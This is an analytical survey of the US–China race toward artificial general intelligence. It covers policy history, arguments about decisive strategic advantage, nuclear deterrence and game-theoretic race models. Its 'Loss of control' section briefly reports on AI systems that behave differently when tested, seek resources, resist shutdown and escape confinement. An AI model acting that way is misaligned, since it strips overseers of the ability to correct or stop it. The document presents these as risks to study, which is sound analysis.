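# US–China competition over artificial general intelligence and the political questions it raises

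## AGI and the idea of a race with China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The largest American AI companies are trying to build it, and many people in Washington believe that the first country to have it could dominate the rest. They nearly always see China as the rival. The two countries have the strongest AI industries in the world, and they were competing over trade, technology and military power well before anyone in government talked much about AGI. Nobody knows how AGI would change that competition, because no state has yet used it at scale. Governments still have to decide what to do before then, and most arguments about those decisions start from the idea that the two countries are in a race.

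### What the terms mean

People who write about AGI disagree on how capable a system must be to qualify. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, sets a lower bar and applies the term to systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. The difference between these definitions matters more now than it did a few years ago.

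AI has become much more capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that an OpenAI model took second place in the 2025 world finals of AtCoder, a programming contest. It also cites research by the group METR, which found that the length of the tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every seven months. By October 2026, AI coding agents, which write software with little supervision, had taken on a crucial role in engineering AI itself, according to Rendall and colleagues. But they warn that AI's abilities grow unevenly, and say there is extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced systems.

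Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. There is a fair case that it has under the CNAS definition, and some academics argue that it has. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Nature* whose title calls the evidence for human-level intelligence "clear". Their own definition requires AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and its uneven abilities count against that. An official in Washington could therefore announce AGI while an official in Beijing denied it, and both could be right about what the machines can do.

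That is harmless until a policy depends on the term "AGI". A treaty that limits AGI, or a threat to attack a rival that is about to build it, works only if both sides can recognise when AGI has arrived. CNAS raises the possibility that there will be no such moment, because AGI may emerge gradually and in ways outsiders can't observe.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Writers tend to discuss AGI and superintelligence together because of a possible intelligence explosion. Once AI does the work of improving AI, each advance could speed up the next, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might take months instead of decades. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on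 AI coding agents. They grant that future progress is highly uncertain, and that sceptics expect procurement, production and everyday adoption to slow down even brilliant ideas.

A post-AGI world is one in which at least one state or company has AGI and can use it at scale. Using it at scale takes compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. The amount of compute available depends on the number and quality of chips. A company that had AGI but only enough chips to run a few hundred copies would not have changed much else. Compute also matters politically because chips are physical goods, so a government can count and withhold them, which it can't do with ideas.

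A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A US executive order of June 2026 uses the phrase "covered frontier models", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

### "Super Intelligence" is not superintelligence

In US government documents from late 2026 onwards, "super intelligence" can simply mean artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump had announced the idea a week earlier, on the day of a speech to the UN General Assembly. He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump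 orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred the name to "superior intelligence".

The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) without changing its legal definition. Lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein explain, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), that SI uses the existing definition of AI in US law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording.

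The government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* within a day of the announcement. Confusion began at once. The summary at the head of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an article for privacy professionals, gives the new term as "superintelligence", in one word. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Someone who hadn't read the order would guess that the force deals with machines far more intelligent than people, but the order uses the term for AI of every kind.

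The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a clearer definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was 28 November 2026. No news outlet appears to have reported a draft by 6 December, though Kratsios may have submitted one without publishing it. Until a new definition becomes law, readers cannot tell from the term "SI" in an American official text how capable the systems in question are.

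### How the race story took hold

Talk of a race is older than the current AI boom. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The next year, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the story of a race, as well as an actual race, could push developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

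In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed export controls restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. Its official reasons were mostly military. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later, and from then on American executives talked about AGI and China together. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

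In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on China, recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the comparison implies three claims, all of them disputed: that AGI is a single thing, that a state can acquire it by a concentrated effort, and that coming second would be a disaster.

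Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning model then on sale. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. R1 made China look like a real contender, which most earlier American accounts had not done.

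On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days, in an order reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. They published it on 23 July under the title "Winning the AI Race". A hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Another executive order later that year, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. By September 2026, Trump was writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

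The goal of the race has changed. The Commission wanted AGI, while the Trump administration's talk of winning has been more about keeping American chips, models and software dominant around the world. That is a contest for markets and influence, which a country can be winning or losing for decades. American politicians call both a "race", which causes a good deal of confusion.

### Whether the two states are racing at all

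The strongest objection to the idea of a race is that China never joined one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made this case in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are a promising step towards it but will probably fall short. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They had instead promoted the spread of AI through the economy, with plans to supply firms with compute and data and a national adoption programme called "AI+". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project.

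They argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as an excuse. OpenAI has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China, and the companies have made the same argument for energy infrastructure and relief from state regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, was still calling in August 2026 for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

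Amadori and colleagues report Ó hÉigeartaigh's view but then list signs that governments are taking an interest. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and Chinese authorities had reportedly warned the country's AI leaders against travel to the United States. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has also called AGI the company's primary objective. This is thin evidence for a state race to AGI. A government that wants to strengthen manufacturing would also fund AI and robotics, and a state can guard its experts without any particular view on superintelligence. The Alibaba remark is more relevant, but it describes a company's goal rather than the state's.

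CNAS gave a better reply in August 2026. It examined China's conduct through four lenses and found a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is still not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it may never be. This is a real shift from the picture in 2025, though well short of what the Commission feared.

Much of the sceptical literature relies on the work of one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, the 2025 essay and the paper that Transformer draws on in its account of Silicon Valley's lobbying. The argument may still be right, but these sources should not be counted as independent support for it. The absence of a visible Chinese crash programme also does not rule one out, since the original Manhattan Project was secret. A modern equivalent would be harder to hide because of the chips and electricity it would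 need, but outsiders might well miss its beginnings.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that American racing could provoke it to start. If so, whether the two countries end up in a race depends partly on how many people in Washington act as if they are already in one.

### What governments have to decide

The political questions are easy to state:

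1. What would a lead in AGI be worth?
2. Should a government race to get one?
3. Should it deny its rival chips?
4. Should it threaten force, or use it, to stop a rival?
5. What could the two governments agree on, and how would each check on the other?
6. Who decides all this at home?

A lead in this race is the time by which one side is ahead, usually a matter of months, and nearly every other question about the race depends on how much that lead is worth. Amadori and colleagues describe three doctrines. At one extreme, the dominance doctrine holds that a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and everyone loses, including the winner of the race. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance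 of power, and a six-month lead is worth about as much as in any other important industry. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across all three.

Someone who holds the dominance doctrine will find it hard to oppose a race, and will favor chip controls and perhaps sabotage. By the same reasoning, the other government has a strong motive to strike first. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: the rival may win it, it may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. An American who expects to win can dismiss the first danger, but the other two do not depend on who is ahead.

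The answers may also change as AGI comes closer. CNAS describes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, one alone has it, and both have it. A preventive attack, meaning force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, makes little sense while both are years away and is most tempting when one is about to succeed. An agreement is generally easier to reach early, because a state that is about to win has less reason to sign. The CNAS study's recommendations are hard to combine. It advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also to keep American technology out of China's AI development, rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. Those other measures might make Chinese officials doubt the purpose of the diplomatic channels. CNAS acknowledges that the tension between rivalry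 and coordination will not go away.

In the United States, companies have so far largely made the decisions about AGI development. According to Tech Policy Press, the June 2026 order invites developers to show the government their frontier models before release, for up to 30 days, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A president, a legislature or the public could each claim a larger say, and might use it to speed up development or stop it.

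Nobody can settle these questions by direct observation, and every other method has a weakness. Theories and formal models rest on assumptions that may be false. No historical case involved a technology that could improve itself. War games record the choices of only a few dozen people, and measurements of today's gap may be a poor guide to the gap after an intelligence explosion. Governments write their strategies partly for rivals to read, and surveys collect opinions about something the respondents have never seen. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the promises made for AGI are nearly impossible to verify in the present, which helps the people making them keep attracting money and attention. These limits are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts that little will change.

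## Theoretical arguments about AGI and national power

People who want to win a race to AGI usually believe that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology, wrote that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense after learning it, in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

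Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that "whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage." He thinks the United States could fall behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the balance of power, but not on superintelligence.

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

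1. One state reaches AGI some months before its rival.
2. AGI speeds up AI research, so a small lead in time becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The leader can turn that capability into economic or military power before the rival catches up.
4. This power is great enough to overcome whatever the rival has left, including nuclear weapons.
5. The leader stays in control of its own AI.

If all five premises hold, the first state to reach AGI can impose its will on all the others. Each premise is plausible, but the argument needs every one of them. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all five holding at about 17%. A government might still take a 17% chance of foreign domination very seriously. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviewed about 300 sources and found experts divided over how far AGI would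 change who holds power.

Jacob Stokes, in a study for CNAS, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and downstream political effects. A state could gain or lose power through them. Mitre (2025), in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce sudden "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, become an independent actor, and create instability during the race. Only the first two depend much on who develops AGI first, so the winner of a race would still face the other three.

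### How much a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one state reaches AGI six months before its rival and then does research ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival reaches AGI, the leader will have made a further 60 months of progress at the old pace. If AGI only doubled the speed of research, that figure would be 12 months.

The rival still passes each milestone six calendar months after the leader, and once its own research speeds up by the same factor, the gap in capability stops growing. The leader therefore gains a decisive advantage only if those 60 months of progress include something decisive that it can build and use within about six months of real time. Wang doubts this, arguing that Chinese labs would follow closely and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

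The table shows how the gap, in months of ordinary progress, changes if the leader pauses for two months when it reaches AGI, or if spies pass all the leader's work to the rival with a one-month delay.

| Speed-up of research | Six-month lead | Leader pauses for two months | Spies deliver the work a month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Tenfold | 60 | 40 | 10 |

Theft does the most damage to a lead in AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked critical information to foreign spies. A model is also easier to steal than a bomb factory, though a thief still needs enough compute to run it. Rivals can copy without theft by using published research or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But distillation requires access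 to those outputs, so a leader that kept its best model in-house would give rivals much less to copy.

Bottlenecks would also shrink the gap. If a fifth of research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, and everything else runs ten times as fast, research overall is only about 3.6 times as fast. The six-month lead then amounts to 21 months of progress instead of 60. Diminishing returns would shrink the gap too, since faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

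Other changes would widen the gap. In an intelligence explosion, the speed-up itself would keep growing. A rival with fewer chips might also get a smaller speed-up from the same AGI, which would lengthen the lead even in calendar time. Whether a six-month lead is long enough to matter therefore depends on how fast research accelerates and how well the leader keeps its secrets.

### Economic growth

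AGI could make a country much richer by doing work that now requires people. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 20% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be twice the size of the second after about 4.5 years and ten times its size after about 15.

No large economy has sustained growth of 20% a year, and the example assumes that the slower economy stays at 3% throughout. If the rival gets AGI six months later and starts growing at 20% too, the leader ends up only 8% larger. An economic advantage as large as Aschenbrenner's argument requires would therefore take years of exclusive access to AGI. Theft or copying would end that exclusivity, and shortages of electricity, materials or building permits could slow the leader's growth before then. The rival might even grow faster by trading with the leader.

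RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines whether a rival can catch up with the leader in AI. It models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Across thousands of combinations of assumptions, the model produced two broad outcomes: either technology spreads and the early lead fades, or these feedbacks are strong enough that even a modest lead compounds until the follower can no longer compete.

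An intelligence explosion is enough to produce a lasting lead, but Sytsma found that ordinary reinvestment can produce one too. Doubting that AI will rapidly improve itself is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a lasting lead. The follower does much better by acting early, while the gap is small. All this assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and never escapes control. These assumptions are generous, and the model is more informative about how dominance could arise than about how likely it is.

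### Influence over information

A state might use AGI to shape what people around the world read and believe, either through the AI systems they consult every day or through mass persuasion. Persuasion by AI is a near-term prospect, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But persuading a whole country is much harder than persuading one person.

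In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon expects AGI to increase distrust and division, as social media has already done in democracies. He finds it fanciful that AGI could quickly get large majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, though little could stop an owner with that power. If he is right, AGI would be better at weakening a rival's society than at winning its loyalty. China might be harder to reach because it blocks most foreign platforms, but its government fears subversion so much that it may still not feel safe.

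Influence also depends on which systems people use, and these may not be the most capable ones. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that cheap Chinese open-weight models are becoming the standard choice for governments in poorer countries that want AI of their own. Even if the United States reached AGI first, much of the world might run on Chinese software.

### Cyber operations and cryptography

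Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so effective that the victim can't retaliate in kind. He asked the senators what Washington would do if a lab announced that it could produce the equivalent of a million elite programmers on demand.

Experience so far suggests that a cyber lead can be short. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the company had extended access to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had a growing number of models with similar capabilities (Defense One, 2026). But none of those companies had a tenfold speed-up, so a post-AGI lead might not disappear as easily.

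It is also unclear how strong hacking capabilities on both sides would affect the chance of war. Fearon thinks they might make war a little less likely, because commanders who suspect that an enemy is inside their systems will hesitate to start a complex operation. Rendall and colleagues worry about leaders who enter a confrontation without suspecting that the enemy has already crippled their forces. Both could be right, depending on what the leaders know. Fearon accepts that if only one side had the capability, it could greatly help that side's conventional operations for a time.

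Code-breaking comes closest so far to a real case. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called on organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*). The next day the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

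Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). They said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses, they said, were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They announced no pause, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs." According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

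A state that secretly broke today's encryption could read much of its rival's traffic, including old messages it had intercepted and stored. This enormous intelligence advantage would shrink as the rival moved to the new standards, which are public, and Washington's warning gives Beijing the same reason to hurry as American banks. A third company, perhaps in China, is also more likely to find such weaknesses given that two have already found them separately. AI seems able to produce a sudden capability of great military value, as the argument for a decisive advantage requires, but exclusive control of that capability may be hard to keep.

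### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear rival

Fearon uses North Korea to show that advantages such as wealth and population count for little against a nuclear state. The country has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Its protection comes from second-strike capability, the ability to destroy some of an attacker's cities even after suffering a nuclear attack. AGI would remove that kind of protection only if it let its owner destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly every one launched in reply.

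AGI might be very good at finding submarines, which requires combining faint signals from many sensors. But an attacker would have to find and sink all of them at about the same time, while also destroying truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores of weapons. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could also add decoys. The researcher Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, argues that the calculations would become intractable for any computer. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, America, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

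A cyberattack would probably not be enough either. Nuclear states can cut their weapons systems off from outside networks and protect orders with random codes printed on paper, which no advance in mathematics would reveal. Damage to communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force. Missile defence could also fail, because hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon sees no reason why they could not bring in small nuclear devices too.

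Pimpale (2026) takes the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that the attacker would need to destroy only enough silos, mobile launchers and submarines that the remaining threat of retaliation was too weak to deter it. AI-assisted research could make it practical to develop and field the necessary weapons.

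Much of this disagreement is about time. The countermeasures that Fearon lists take months or years to put in place, and a rival could act too late. But the attacker has to build things too, and filling an ocean with sensors is slow and others would probably notice. A country ahead in design would still have to wait for shipyards and factories, then risk its own cities on an untested plan. A six-month lead looks far too short for this. A lead of several years, with AI running the factories, is harder to dismiss.

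Scholars also disagree about how much to speculate about AGI's capabilities. Fearon objects that if we assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit, no policy can protect against it and there is nothing left to discuss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Both points are fair, but Fearon's case is strong against AGI as most people define it and weaker against superintelligence, whose limits nobody knows.

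Fear of a disarming strike could do harm even if such a strike remained impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that states worried about a first strike might be quick to launch their own weapons in a crisis. Such states might also hand launch decisions to machines, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. China has far fewer warheads and missile submarines than the United States, so an American lead in AGI would probably frighten Beijing sooner than an equal Chinese lead would frighten Washington.

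Smaller gains would also remain possible under deterrence. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater nuclear risk. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, but neither government would learn from it how much nuclear risk the other would accept.

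### Loss of control

All of this assumes that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. Companies train AI systems largely by rewarding good behaviour, but many different aims can lead a system to behave well in training, and it may later act on quite different aims. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Whatever a system's aims, more resources and protection from shutdown would help it achieve them, so it could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. Mitre describes an AGI that breaks out of its confinement, acts across the internet and resists being turned off.

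If a state built a system powerful enough to dominate every rival and then lost control of it, the system would hold the decisive advantage. Whether the United States or China had built it, the AI would have no reason to spare the rival country. Nuclear weapons don't pose this problem because, as AI Frontiers notes, they need human operators, whereas superintelligence would act by itself.

A smaller failure might harm one country much more than the other. An AGI that wrecked its owner's power grid before engineers shut it down would give the other side an advantage. So the two governments share an interest in preventing the worst accidents, but their interests in preventing smaller ones differ somewhat. They may also disagree about how likely the worst is. Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the evidence did not justify extreme confidence in either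 direction.

The danger weakens the case for racing at full speed, even for someone who believes in a decisive advantage. A leader with a six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up could spend two months on safety tests and still be four months ahead, equal to 40 months of ordinary progress, if nobody stole its work. But a government would need to be confident about the size of its lead to do this, and one that suspects its rival is only two weeks behind will find it much harder to wait.

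### Political effects at home

AGI could also disrupt the country that builds it. Rapid automation might put many people out of work and turn them against the technology, and a government facing strikes and angry voters could find it hard to exploit its lead abroad. According to World Bank figures cited by Graylin, more than 60% of American workers are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with about 40% in China. Some of those workers will become more productive rather than lose their jobs. Still, CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

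A small group might also use AGI to take power. Heads of state, military officers and company executives now depend on thousands of people who can refuse an order, and an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. Fearon cites work on such coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and doubts that anyone could safely trust their own government with godlike powers. This is a problem for Altman and Amodei's claim that democracies should get to AGI first, because a democracy that did so might not remain a democracy. China's leaders might also worry that someone else could take control of their ministries through an AI system capable of running them.

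### Why capability takes time to become power

A state with AGI would still have to convert it into power. CNAS points out that AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about training, command and supply, often while departments disagree. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the argument more broadly. They call AI transformative but expect human and organisational change, more than capability, to set the pace of its effects. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise holds that great powers rise more by spreading a technology through the economy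 than by inventing it.

Bureaucracy could reduce the military value of a short lead in AI. Graylin writes that certifying a model for sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. At that pace, a six-month lead would end before the armed forces were allowed to use the model that created it. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays.

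This is a good argument against instant dominance, but it can be taken too far. Governments waive rules in emergencies. AGI could also do much of the engineering, paperwork and planning that now causes delay, and a state that let it do so might pull well ahead of one that did not. It would be harder to speed up physical construction or overcome mistrust between people. The value of a lead in AGI could therefore range from very little to a great deal, depending on how good a state already was at adopting technology.

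### Choices in the four phases

The most important choice depends on which of the four phases in the CNAS study the two countries have reached.

As the United States and China pursue AGI, each has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is itself dangerous because governments may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. Brundage thinks competition already makes companies cut corners and expects more speed to make that worse. Kreps's argument is weakest on transparency, because racing gives both sides reasons to hide what they are doing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States avoid the choice between racing and slowing down by concentrating on resilience, so that it could withstand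 hostile uses of AI however the technology develops.

When one state is close to AGI, its rival must decide whether to let it finish. The rival could accept second place, bargain for a share of the benefits, or resort to sabotage or force. Its beliefs about the leader may matter as much as the facts. Mitre warns that governments could act on mistaken ideas of what AGI makes possible, as they feared doing in the Cold War. In Sytsma's economic model, the follower gains most from acting before the gap has widened, which adds to the pressure. The leader can ease that pressure by offering guarantees, but it can't easily prove that it will keep them once it has AGI.

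The first state to build AGI has to decide how to use its lead while it lasts. It could press its rival for concessions, but a nuclear-armed rival can respond to demands on its vital interests by raising the risk of war. It could use the time to make its systems safer. It could also offer the rival some of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous development. Situational Awareness proposes a version of this, arguing that American leadership is the only realistic route to a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence. To accept such a deal, Beijing would have to believe that Washington would honour it despite being overwhelmingly stronger.

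When both countries have AGI, they mainly have to choose which uses to forbid and how to keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else. Mitre's "malicious mentor", an AGI that guides a non-expert through making a virulent piece of malware or another weapon, would threaten both countries. Fearon thinks they could find a common interest in containing AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, as Washington and Moscow did in limiting the spread of nuclear arms. Containing these weapons would be harder, because the same AI systems would also help design medicines, and inspectors would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Open-weight models add to the difficulty because no government can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

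## Formal models of a two-country race

Whether a government should race depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A modeller specifies the players, their choices, and a number, called a payoff, that measures how good each outcome is for each player. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

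No model can reveal how dangerous AGI is. What a model can do is show which beliefs about the danger would make racing sensible.

### Trading safety for speed

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *k*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *k* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

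A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and we can find it by asking what one team would gain by lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

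1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε × *se*/*μ*.
3. If it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks with safety than stronger ones. If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters, and the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by cutting corners on safety. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

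The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas when *μ* is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Teams without it are careful because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows that cutting corners might. But between milder rivals, as in the second row, it can be slightly safer when teams know everything than when each knows only its own strength.

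Nobody knows the right value of *μ* for AGI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams cannot stay out of the race and that a team can remove all the danger by going slowly enough.

### Luck and secrecy

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which the weaker one sometimes wins. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *d* is 0.3, the stronger state wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 20.

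Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little extra speed is more likely to settle the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon caution. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 6.

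Secrecy also has dangers. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind. The United States rushed to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

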